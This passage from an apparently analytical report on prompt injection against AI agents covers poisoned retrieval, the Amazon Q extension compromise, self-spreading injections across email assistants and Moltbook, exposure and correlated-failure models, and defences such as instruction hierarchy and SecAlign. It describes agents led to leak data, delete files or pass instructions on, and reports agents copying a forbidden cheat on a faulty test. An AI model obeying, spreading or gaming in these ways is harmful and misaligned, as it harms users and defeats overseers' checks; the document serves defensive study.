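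The basic system still gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions it had answered correctly before the attack. The rate was 24.4% for the most resistant system, which let the model work through a much larger body of text on the topic and compare the parts. Both were about 92% accurate without an attack, so the difference came from how each system handled conflicting passages. A third system, which had ten copies of the model debate the evidence, often detected a contradiction but could not reliably resolve it. Even without an attack, it failed to answer 41.4% of the questions, though Korn warns that differences from the original design may partly explain this.

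In all these tests, the attacker writes each passage for a known question. This is realistic for common questions, such as which product to buy, but the percentages therefore do not measure the damage to a whole knowledge base. They also measure only wrong answers, and an agent would still have to act on a wrong answer to cause harm.

Filters that screen retrieved documents can look better in published tests than they would in use. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 evaluations of defences and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate for the setting the defence would actually use. Without that rate, readers can't tell how many honest documents a filter would throw away. Kumar and Sahaym also found that detection depended heavily on how researchers had constructed the planted documents, so a filter may be recognising a quirk of the test set. Ahmed and colleagues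 do give a false-positive rate. Their combination of three checks, on the user's message, the retrieved text and the model's answer, cut attack success from 71.4% to 11.3% and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless cases. Those tests mixed planted documents with attacks typed by users. (Designs that isolate untrusted documents from an agent's decisions come later.)

### What coding agents share

Coding agents use shared material such as public documentation, which the fake Python site described earlier exploited, and repositories, the project folders that programmers publish for others to copy. They also depend on packages and extensions that thousands of people install from the same place. Chu adds shared tool servers, which give agents tools and a written description of each one. A malicious server can hide instructions in those descriptions, and an agent may be unable to tell it from an honest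 one.

Coding agents can often run commands on the user's computer, so an injection in a project file can do more than one in a paper under review. In October 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, acknowledged in the bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that a malicious file could lead its coding agents to run certain commands without asking the user. The user first had to open a chat and direct the agent to the file. A flaw described in AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) needed no injection at all. Commands in a malicious project's configuration files could run automatically once the user had marked the project as trusted. The two flaws could have similar results for someone who copies a malicious repository, but a model less likely to follow injected instructions would help only with the first.

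The best-documented attack through shared software is the July 2025 compromise of the extension that adds Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, to the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token in the system that builds the extension had overly broad permissions. An attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and version 1.84.0 automatically included that code. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* explains that the code was designed to call Q's command-line agent when the extension started. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) says the aim was to delete users' files and cloud resources.

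The attack failed because a syntax error kept the attacker's code from running properly. AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing in any customer's systems. The bulletin doesn't state how many people had installed version 1.84.0, so the number of agents the instruction could have reached is unknown.

Amazon's account changed as it investigated. The first version of its bulletin, dated 23 July and preserved in thenote.app's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), mentioned only an attempted change and stated that no end users were affected. Two days later, Amazon updated the bulletin to acknowledge that the malicious code had shipped with the extension.

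In this attack, the extension itself would have passed the instruction to the agent, probably in the same way as a request from the user, whereas a hidden line in a PDF works only if the agent reads it and mistakes it for a command. The attack could therefore have reached every computer that started that version. But the attacker needed a way into a trusted project, which is much harder to get than a webpage. A programming mistake stopped the attack before any model received the instruction, so the case doesn't show whether Amazon's agent would have obeyed.

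AWS replaced the exposed credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0 so that nobody else could install it. The old version remained on computers where it was already installed, so AWS had to ask those customers to update, along with anyone who had made their own copy of the extension.

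## Agents that pass an injection on to other agents

An agent that obeys an injection may pass it on by emailing the planted text to other people, as Greshake and colleagues' mock assistant did, or by reposting an altered image. Each new copy then has its own readers. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, distinguishes the danger of shared inputs, where one poisoned item reaches many agents in parallel, from that of worms, which copy themselves from agent to agent without human help.

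A broadcast on its own is limited by its reach, but with contagion the total can grow far beyond the first readers. (Agents can also fail together without any contact, because they share a model or a source, as the next section explains.)

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure contagion with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people that one infected person infects. For agents, it is the number of further agents that one affected agent affects:

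R = new agents contacted × chance that each contact passes the injection on

Suppose 1,000 agents read a post and 2% of them obey it. If those 20 agents pass nothing on, the attack affects no others. But if each sends the instruction to ten new agents, and 20% of the recipients obey it and do the same, each affected agent affects two more on average (R = 2). The first 20 agents then affect 40 more, those affect 80, and the total after five rounds is 1,260. Growth slows only when unaffected agents start to run out.

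If just 5% of recipients obey, R is 0.5. The 20 agents affect ten more, then five, and the total levels off at about 40. Whenever R is below 1, the final total is the starting number divided by (1 − R). An R of 0.9 would therefore turn 20 affected agents into 200, even though the injection eventually dies out.

### One image among a million simulated agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated the spread of a single altered image through populations of up to a million agents. Each agent ran on the open model LLaVA-1.5, with a short chat history and an album of recent images. In every round, the simulation paired all the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked the other about it. The other answered and saved the image in its own album. The researchers designed the altered image so that agents would tend to choose it and then produce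 a harmful sentence fixed in advance.

If *c* is the share of agents carrying the image, their equation for its spread is:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term counts new carriers. A carrier has to question an agent without the image, which happens in a share c(1 − c) of the pairs, and β is the chance that the image then passes to that agent. The term is halved because there are half as many pairs as agents. The second term counts carriers that lose the image because newer images push it out of a full album, and γ is the chance that this happens to a carrier in a given round.

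The image dies out if β ≤ 2γ, which is equivalent to R ≤ 1. An early carrier infects about β/2 agents per round for 1/γ rounds on average, so R = β/(2γ). For example, if β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, R is 4 and the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, or 75%. Raising γ to 0.4 lowers R to 1, and the image slowly disappears. Gu and colleagues offer β ≤ 2γ as a target for defences but leave open how to meet it.

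In their main tests, with 256 agents, 98% to 99% produced the harmful sentence in the 24th round. Ordinary text injections and instructions written inside an image affected no agents. The million-agent run reached almost everyone before the 32nd round. To save computation, the researchers started that run with the image in 1,024 albums, although the paper's opening figure describes a single starting agent. By their formula, starting from one agent would have taken about 14 more rounds, even with perfect transmission and no recovery. This would have affected the speed of the spread more than its final extent.

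The assumptions about memory and pairing matter more. Every agent meets a random partner in every round, so no group is ever isolated from the rest, and the agent that answers always saves the image. When the researchers cut the albums from the usual ten images to two, the share of agents that had produced the harmful sentence by the 16th round fell from 86–94% to 68–78%.

The agents also ran on a model that the researchers had used to prepare the image. When half the agents ran on LLaVA and half on InstructBLIP, the attack still compromised nearly all of them, but the researchers had prepared that image on both models. Altered images rarely work on models they were not prepared on, so a real population with many different models would probably include many agents that the image could not affect.

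In some runs with smaller changes to the image, the image kept spreading, but many of the agents carrying it stopped producing the exact harmful sentence. An agent can therefore pass an injection on without acting on it, so counting harmful actions could miss much of the spread.

*AgentWorm* (2026) applies a similar equation to a worm whose victims recover when their operators reset them. In its tests of spread through webpages, each further hop succeeded 86% of the time. At that rate, if each agent has two contacts per cycle, its formula gives about 31% of agents affected at any moment, even if operators clean up half the affected agents every cycle. This is a projection for a network in which all agents have the same number of contacts, and nobody has observed it.

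### Emails that copy themselves

An email assistant with retrieval looks up a user's old messages when it drafts a new one. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tested whether a malicious email could spread through this step. The assistant retrieves the email, copies its instructions into a draft, and sends them to someone whose assistant also stores them.

The researchers built an assistant and ran it on 2,000 real emails from 20 employees of Enron, a failed US energy company whose emails are public. They counted an attack as successful only if the assistant retrieved the malicious email, copied its instructions word for word, and added private information from the user's other messages. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails at a time, the attack succeeded in about 20% of replies and of expanded drafts. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote an email from a subject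 line alone.

The worm would therefore reach about one new assistant for every five emails. An assistant that wrote to ten different people would affect two others, giving an R of 2. In a real office, many of those emails would go to the same few colleagues, which would lower R. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the copied instructions and private information are visible in the draft, so a user who reads it before sending can stop the spread, but users don't get that chance if the assistant sends replies automatically.

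In a second test, the researchers passed the email along chains of 20 assistants. Copying and leaking succeeded almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate fell to 64% by the last hop. The researchers supplied the malicious email to the model at each hop, so these figures don't account for the possibility that a real assistant might not retrieve it.

A worm is easier to spot because it copies itself. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares each draft with the emails used to write it and warns the user if they are too similar. It caught every attack in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary drafts. It did less well on a different collection of emails, and they did not test it against an adaptive attack. The experiments all took place in a laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats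 the study as proof that such a worm is feasible and notes that nobody observed one on public email systems.

### Agents that persuade other agents

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied instructions that spread through ordinary conversation. They connected agents in pairs, let them exchange messages, and then wiped the conversations, leaving only each agent's files. The instructions were to do something, such as advertise a cryptocurrency or delete a user's files, and to persuade the next agent to do the same.

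An agent that stored the instructions in a file it loaded at every startup affected the next agent 55% of the time. An agent that stored them elsewhere did so only 17% of the time, mostly because it never brought the subject up. Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the number of affected agents grows when each one meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of passing the instructions on. At 55%, two new contacts would be enough.

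Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted almost completely, and Sonnet refused to pass the instructions on even when they were in its own file. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model is not always safer. Giving agents other work also helped, because they often kept working on a coding task and did not spread the message.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions was the most effective protection. It stopped nearly all transmission, even after the researchers tried to develop messages to overcome it. Warnings worked far better against these messages than against altered sound, perhaps because a warned agent can easily recognise a request to copy a message to everyone.

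The researchers then tried the same approach on a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but the injection failed to spread through messages alone. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and reposts were too diluted to affect other agents. A version that relied partly on ordinary malicious software spread moderately well among agents running Gemini 3 Flash.

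### What happened on Moltbook

The real Moltbook opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit, except that people take part through agents, many of which run on OpenClaw. It offers a rare chance to see how agents treat each other's instructions outside a laboratory.

Estimates of how many posts were malicious vary widely. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched about 483,000 posts and comments from nine days and flagged 15,915 attacks. They classed only 3.7% of these as prompt injections, about 590 in total, or roughly one per 800 posts and comments. A separate scan of the same material found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, nearly nine times as many. Zhang and Mei's categories are also loose, since one of their examples of prompt injection is a post describing a flaw in the site's voting system.

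The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites an assessment that flagged 506 prompt injections in the first 72 hours. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) classes 12.8% of 370,737 posts from the first 12 days as adversarial, a broader category than injection. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found language that might prompt an action in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. But their word list included "use" and "should", so it would also match a lot of harmless advice.

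Agents rarely expressed compliance in their replies. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9% of replies to attack posts as compliant, 7.5% as defensive, and 17% as philosophical discussion of the post. Most of the rest were neutral. Manik and Wang found that posts with instructions drew a larger share of cautionary replies than other posts. Zenity Labs, a security research group, describes an attempt to steal cryptocurrency in which some agents pointed out the trick and warned others. These replies don't show what the agents did next, because an agent can reply "good idea" and do nothing, or follow an instruction without replying.

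Attack posts also got about six times the average score of other posts, but scores are an unreliable measure of what agents thought, because the top post had 730,718 upvotes on a site with about 27,000 agents.

Repeated posts are similarly weak evidence of contagion, because one owner can run many accounts. *Behind the Prompt* found that about a third of posts were duplicates. In the largest operation that Zhang and colleagues identified, 136 agent names posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times. Almost 89% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and both agents replied to each other in only 4% of the pairs that interacted. This pattern looks much more like broadcasting than like a chain of agents passing a message along.

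The best evidence that posts led agents to act comes from Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. In a live test on other people's agents, Zenity Labs published posts linking to its own harmless page. In less than a week, visitors from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries opened the link. Zenity Labs counts each address as a separate agent, which is only approximate. It does not know how many agents read the posts, so it cannot calculate what share complied, and opening a link is a much smaller step than sending money or deleting files. Agents mostly ignored simple injections in its laboratory tests, but the live test shows that posts alone can get many agents to act.

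Moltbook also has its own broadcast channel. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), every agent fetches a file of instructions from the site every 30 minutes and works through it as a checklist. The number of posts rose by 160% after the site changed its instructions on 25 February, and fell by 48% after the file was redesigned around 1 March. Each comparison covers a week or less on either side of the change, so other events may have contributed. Users accept the site's instructions when they connect an agent, so the file is not an injection. But an attacker who took control of it could reach every active agent within half an hour, without agents having to pass anything on to each other.

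### Copying without an injection

Harmful behaviour can also spread when nobody has planted an instruction. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating in a way its instructions forbade.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on the same OpenAI model. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent in each network cheated every time. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the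 share was 12% at that point.

This is copied behaviour rather than injection, because the neighbours' code contained a working solution but no command to use it. The spread also stopped at the next task, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In smaller experiments with other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases instead of copying an accepted cheat.

The result still matters for injections, because an agent misled by one may leave work that others imitate. Marking the work as bad may not prevent this. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the shared record also cheated.

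### How far the simulations apply

Gu and colleagues' equation describes contagion reasonably well, but its predictions depend on β and γ, which nobody has measured in a deployed network. Their simulation makes β high by giving agents a familiar model and a new partner every round. β is probably much lower on a site like Moltbook, where agents run on different models and many posts disappear from view within minutes. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for successful spread on Moltbook and found several attempts but no clear success.

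Recovery could be faster or slower than in the simulation. A company that runs all its agents centrally could add a warning to every agent at once, but an email worm could sit in a mailbox for years. Resetting agents one at a time may also fail, because agents that are still affected can pass the injection back to those already reset.

Contagion also adds little for an attacker who can already reach every agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that any post on Moltbook can reach any agent, so flooding the site with posts may be easier than designing one that spreads by itself. In a team of coding agents that share a computer, an attacker may need to take over only one.

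The simulations seem most relevant to companies whose agents pass work to each other. Suppose one agent reads customers' emails and sends requests to a second, which can issue refunds. An outsider can write only to the first, so the attack succeeds only if that agent passes the instruction on. Both agents may well run on the same model, and the second has more reason to trust a message from the company's own agent than a stranger's post. But a chain like this might have only two or three agents, and the rapid growth in the simulations needs many more.

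Estimating R in the field would require tracing which agents received an instruction from which others. Zenity Labs came closest when it noticed other agents republishing variations of its posts, but it gave only examples and did not report how many agents followed the link from those copies.

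## How exposure grows when many agents read the same sources

An artifact can affect thousands of agents without any of them passing it on, if enough of them read it and respond in the same way. The five conditions for harm give a way to estimate how many. Each condition rules out some agents, so the number left at the end is a product:

exposure = agents × share that read the artifact × share whose input keeps the instruction × compliance rate × share with the needed permission and no effective check

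The first two terms together give the artifact's reach. The last term combines two conditions because a permission doesn't help an attacker if a check always blocks its use.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a webpage carries an instruction to make a payment, and a million agents are in use the week the page is published.

| Step | Share that passes | Agents left |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | – | 1,000,000 |
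| Open the page | 1% | 10,000 |
| Receive the instruction after software converts the page | 50% | 5,000 |
| Follow it | 2% | 100 |
| Can pay, with no effective check | 10% | 10 |

The exposure is ten agents. Cutting the last share from 10% to 1% would reduce the exposure as much as cutting the compliance rate from 2% to 0.2%. Errors in the shares also multiply, so if each true value could be anywhere from half to double the figure in the table, the exposure could range from fewer than one agent to 160.

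Each share has to be measured among the agents that passed the previous step. Suppose half of the 5,000 agents run on a weak model that follows 4% of such instructions, and the other half on a strong model that follows none. The average compliance rate is 2%. If only one of the halves can pay, multiplying the averages gives an exposure of 50, but the true figure is 100 if that half runs on the weak model and zero if it runs on the strong one.

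Researchers have measured the compliance rate far more often than the other terms, but the rate varies between artifacts. In the largest test of live webpages, models followed 1.6% of the instructions, while attacks tuned for a particular model often worked more than half the time. *AgentCanary* covers 12 models in three agent frameworks and reports that risk differed sharply depending on how an attack arrived, for example through outside content, a compromised tool or the agent's stored memory. Agents that avoided harm had often failed to recognise the attack, so some of them may have avoided it by luck.

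Tests of PDF tools and page representations provide partial evidence on how often instructions survive conversion. But nobody has published the share of agents that read a given artifact. Zenity Labs, for example, counted the visitors who followed its link from Moltbook but not the agents that saw the posts.

Evidence on permissions is indirect. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from DataDome, a web-traffic monitoring company. In a sample of requests from Muse, Meta's personal agent, 8.9% went to sensitive pages such as logins, shopping carts, payment pages and forms. Most of these were forms. Muse clearly does more than read, but a visit to a form doesn't show that the agent submitted it or acted without human review. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the PitchBook analyst Rudy Yang, who thinks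 agents can't yet take a full part in online commerce because payments and liability remain unsolved. If he is right, the share of agents with the necessary permissions is still low for attacks that need a payment, though not for those that only need to send an email.

### Why the average is not enough

The formula gives an expected number. The actual number could be close to it for every artifact, or it could be zero for most artifacts and very large for a few.

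Let N be the number of agents that read an artifact, and let F be the chance that any one of them fails, meaning that it acts harmfully. (For simplicity, F here combines all the steps after reading.) F varies between artifacts, since one may fool nobody and another nearly everyone. If the agents fail independently of each other once the artifact is fixed, the number affected has:

mean = N·E[F]

variance = N·E[F(1−F)] + N²·Var(F)

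E[ ] means the average over artifacts, and Var(F) measures how much F varies between them. The first part of the variance comes from chance, like the variation in the number of heads in N coin tosses, and the second comes from differences between artifacts. The first part grows in proportion to N and the second in proportion to N squared, so with many readers the second part is much larger unless F is almost constant.

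The table compares three invented cases with 10,000 readers each.

| How the agents fail | Mean | Standard deviation | Agents affected by the worst artifact in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fails independently, 1% of the time | 100 | about 10 | about 125 |
| One artifact in ten works, on 10% of agents | 100 | about 300 | about 1,000 |
| All fail together on 1% of artifacts | 100 | about 995 | 10,000 |

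In the first case, the variance is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99, so the standard deviation is about 10. In the third case, F is always 0 or 1, so the luck term is zero and the variance is 10,000² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 990,000.

In the first case, a company can plan for about 100 incidents per artifact. In the third case, one artifact in 100 compromises every agent that reads it, and the other 99 have no effect. Past experience is a poor guide in the third case, because the company has a 60% chance of seeing 50 harmless artifacts in a row.

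It doesn't take much correlation to make a difference. The correlation between the outcomes of any two agents is

ρ = Var(F) / (E[F] × (1 − E[F]))

which is 0 in the first case, about 0.09 in the second and 1 in the third. With ρ at only 0.01, the standard deviation is already about 100, ten times what it would be if the agents were independent. Someone who compared two agents at a time would hardly notice a correlation that small.

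The mean also assumes that the attacker picks an artifact at random, but an attacker who can test many artifacts on a copy of the model will publish the one that works best. This gains nothing if every artifact has the same 1% chance of working on each agent, but if all the agents fail together on 1% of artifacts, it raises the expected number affected from 100 to 10,000. Average compliance rates therefore understate the danger from a careful attacker. They are more accurate for the jokes and protest notices that make up most of the instructions on live webpages, since few people seem to have tuned them.

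### Whether different models fail together

Agents that run on the same model are the most likely to fail together, but they don't always. All the agents in Vaid's networks ran on one model, and fewer than half of those with a cheating neighbour cheated. Agents on the same model can behave differently because the model's output is partly random and each agent has different material in its context.

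Differences between users may not reduce exposure much. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a seller's generic directions raised acceptance of its product in all 18 combinations of environment and simulated customer. But the simulated customers were language models, which may be why they reacted alike.

A mixture of models would protect better if each had different weaknesses. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, tested this for commercial systems that recognised speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text, using 11 datasets that each had results from three competing systems. On one set of 2,000 recordings, speech recognisers from Microsoft, IBM and Google failed on 22%, 26% and 47% respectively. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on the same recording 2.7%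 of the time, but they did so 12.9% of the time.

The same pattern appeared in every dataset. Based on the failure rates that Toups and colleagues list, joint failure was about three times as common on one set of reviews as it would be if the systems failed independently, and roughly 200 times as common on the two sets of recordings where the systems made the fewest errors. Some of this could come from items that are hard for any system, such as an unclear recording. Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another or for a person. They easily labelled a sample of the faces that all three systems got wrong.

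Improving one system did little to fix the failures it shared with all the others. Items that every system got wrong made up 27% of the items on which a system could have improved, but only 10% of those on which it did. A developer who makes a model more resistant to injection on average may likewise leave it vulnerable to the attacks that work on every model.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both answered wrongly. The average was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, against 33% for random guessing, and 42% across 349 models on another, against 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models that shared neither.

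Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A company that buys models from two suppliers to spread its risk may therefore not reduce that risk at all.

More recent studies support this, with some qualifications. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a test of 15 models, reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 rarely failed together. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) finds that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. That comparison covers only 46 questions, and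 not all of its results are statistically significant.

All these studies measure ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers on a law exam, and the correlation could be stronger or weaker for injections. Whether an injection that works on one model also works on others seems to depend on the kind of artifact. Altered images and recordings mostly work only on the models they were prepared for and close relatives, which limits joint failure to the agents that run those models. Words in an image carry over better, and fake pop-ups carried over best, though only in tests on open models.

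In Zscaler's sandbox, the four models that paid the scam came from two companies, Meta and Google. That fits the finding that models from the same company fail alike, but four cases are too few to rely on. For attacks written in readable text, it is a poor assumption that models fail independently, though it also looks unlikely that every model would fail together.

A better estimate would need the overlap between models as well as each model's own rate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For injections, the equivalent would be the share of artifacts that both models obey, out of those that at least one obeys. If two models each obeyed 10 artifacts and had 5 in common, the overlap would be 5 out of 15,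 or a third. The 100 live pages that Khodayari and colleagues gave to 13 models would be a good place to start, since every model received the same pages.

### What concentrates reading

Agents can only fail together on an artifact that they all read. Several things push them towards the same pages.

Search is one way that many agents end up reading the same page. An agent that gets thirty results and opens four will usually favour those at the top, so a small change in a page's rank can greatly change how many agents read it. The fake Python documentation site was full of search terms so that it would rank higher.

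Agents from rival companies may also use the same search index. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon now run their own bots to index pages. Pogorelec says this reduces AI companies' reliance on Bing, Google and Brave. When several companies still rely on the same one of those three, a page that ranks well there can reach users of competing products. Separate indexes should make this less likely, though each company's index still serves all of its own users. I know of no public data on how often different agents receive the same results for the same question.

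A stored index also makes the number of requests to a page a poor measure of how many readers it reaches. A crawler may fetch a page once, and the saved copy may then help answer thousands of questions without another visit. Conversely, *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, describes billions of requests to sites on Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, in which bots fetched pages that had not changed since their last visit. A site owner's logs can therefore greatly understate or overstate an artifact's reach.

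A few products also do most of the reading. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* tracks visits to more than 5,000 websites. Assistants that fetch a page to answer a user's question make 3.8% of the bot visits, and ChatGPT's fetcher alone makes 3.3%, nearly nine-tenths of the assistants' total. In DataDome's September data on agents that use a browser, ChatGPT's cloud browser made the most requests and Muse made 33%, so together they made at least two-thirds. One product can run on several models, and these counts miss agents that don't identify themselves. Even so, an artifact that worked only on ChatGPT could affect a large share of the agents that read it.

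Some agents also read without a request from the user. Moltbook's agents fetch the site's instructions every 30 minutes, and the proactive assistants that Wang and colleagues studied decide when to offer help. Agents on a fixed schedule read within the same short period, which leaves less chance to remove an artifact before most of them have seen it.

### Growth in agent use

Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching sites on the company's network is now automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. Cloudflare said at a briefing in August 2026 that agent traffic had grown about 1,700% in a year, according to DeveloperZine's *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか*. Osmonbekov cites a much higher figure from the security company HUMAN Security. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in its *Data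 Insights* in November 2026 how much agent work the world's AI chips could do.

| Reported by | What it measures | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Osmonbekov, from HUMAN Security | Traffic from agents that take actions such as clicking links and filling in forms | About 80-fold in a year |
| DeveloperZine, from Cloudflare | Traffic from AI agents | About 18-fold in a year |
| Pogorelec, from DataDome | Requests from agents that use a browser | 4.7-fold in a month, from 12.5 million to 58.2 million |
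| Pogorelec, from DataDome | All AI bot traffic, including crawlers | 1.4-fold in a quarter |
| Epoch AI | Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold in a year |

The highest growth rates start from a small base. DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion AI requests between July and September, and Meta's two crawlers made half of them. If September was an average month, agents that use a browser made less than 1% of that month's AI requests. In HUMAN Security's data, crawlers that collect training material still made up 67.5% of AI traffic. These crawlers may copy an artifact, but they have no access to a user's email account or saved card.

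The totals also depend on whose websites are counted. Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of webpage requests to bots in June, while Known Agents puts bots at 35% of visits to its sites. No company sees traffic across the whole web, and the filters used to count bots can miss agents that browse like people. All the sources report that agent use is rising quickly, but none supports an estimate of how many agents would read a particular page.

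Epoch AI's figure measures how much agent work the chips could support, so it does not solve this problem. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI hardware, uses a related measure called Agents per Megawatt. The test replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a system and finds how many agents the system can run at once, at an acceptable speed, for each megawatt of power. Neither measure depends on what the agents read, so neither can be used to count the agents that a shared source reaches.

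If capacity quadruples and people use it to give their existing agents tasks four times as long, a given webpage may gain no readers. The extra capacity could also go to coding agents that work on private projects and never open the page. A page can also gain readers without any new capacity when it moves from tenth place to first in a search ranking.

A compute shortage could raise the compliance rate in the formula even as agent use grew more slowly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that if current trends continue, agent work will become more expensive and everyday users will move to cheaper, smaller models. Small models were the most likely to follow instructions on live webpages. Epoch AI also expects small models to improve quickly, which might offset this effect if they also become more resistant to injected instructions.

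### Many machines reacting to one signal

The exposure formula counts agents, which works well when each one harms only its own user. But some harms depend on how many agents act at the same time. One agent selling a few shares doesn't noticeably affect the price, but a million doing so within a minute could cause a crash.

*AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies attacks on agents and calls this danger a systemic trap. In one version, a congestion trap, an attacker publishes a signal that sends many similar agents after the same limited resource. A false headline might make financial agents sell at the same time, or a page that looks valuable might attract so many agents that the site fails. In another version, each agent's action changes what the others see, and their reactions amplify the first move.

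Neither version requires an agent to disobey its user. An agent that sells on bad news may be doing what its user wants, so training it to ignore injected instructions would not help. The harm comes from false information and from the number of agents that act on it at the same time.

Franklin and colleagues describe systemic traps as more theoretical than most other attacks they cover, and expect them to emerge as agents become widespread. They base their argument partly on the similarity that Toups and colleagues found between models, and partly on older cases. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, one large automated sell order set off rapid trading among other programs, which passed futures contracts back and forth and then withdrew from the market. The crash shows how machines can amplify a shock, but it began with a real order rather than a false message.

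The false Associated Press tweet of 2013 is a closer match. On 23 April, hackers took over the news agency's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 1% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast once the agency and the White House denied the story. Many observers blamed trading programs that scanned the news for keywords, but people were also selling, and other programs may have reacted only to the falling price.

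Those programs were not AI agents in the sense used here, and the tweet contained no instructions for them. But it came from a source their owners had good reason to trust, so one stolen account was enough to move a whole market. Prices could recover once the correction reached the same readers through the same channels, but an agent that has emailed a private file to a stranger can't undo that when a correction arrives.

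## Defences in the model and in how it reads

A developer can't control which pages an agent reads, but can make the model less likely to obey instructions planted in them. Four common ways to do this are training the model to rank instructions by their source, marking outside text as untrusted, screening that text with a separate detector, and warning the model in its standing instructions. None of these limits what an agent can do once an injection succeeds.

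In October 2026, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues tested versions of all four in *INFUSE*. They gave agents 40 computing tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up systems, and planted instructions in the file names, file contents, settings, archives and command output that the agents would read. The 56 attack scenarios included leaking passwords, creating administrator accounts and installing malicious packages. The experiment covered 19 models and 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 of them without a defence.

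The researchers compared defences using 20 of the attacks, up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, and five models. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded 58.2% of the time in this deliberately hard set.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Hardened instructions (a warning with constant reminders) | 14.3% |
| Markers around outside text | About 26% |
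| Rewriting outside text in neutral language | About 42% |
| Qwen Guard, a separate detector | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a separate detector | 44.0% |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers tested the instructions, markers and rewriting on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the five models. The gap between hardened instructions and the detectors is probably too large for the missing tasks to explain.

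### Training a model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy*, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, proposed training a model on examples of conflicting instructions, so that it learns to follow the source with more authority. At about the same time, another team's StruQ put the user's request and the outside data in separate fields, and trained the model to follow only the instructions in the request field.

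Meta SecAlign, a set of models released in 2025, came out of that second line of work. A training example pairs an input that contains a planted instruction with two answers, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the planted instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely.

Nguyen and colleagues compared two SecAlign models with the ordinary Llama models they were built on, using 20 attacks on each of 20 tasks. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the larger one. The larger model's 74% relative reduction is close to the 75% reduction from hardened instructions, but the two tests used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear which defence is stronger.

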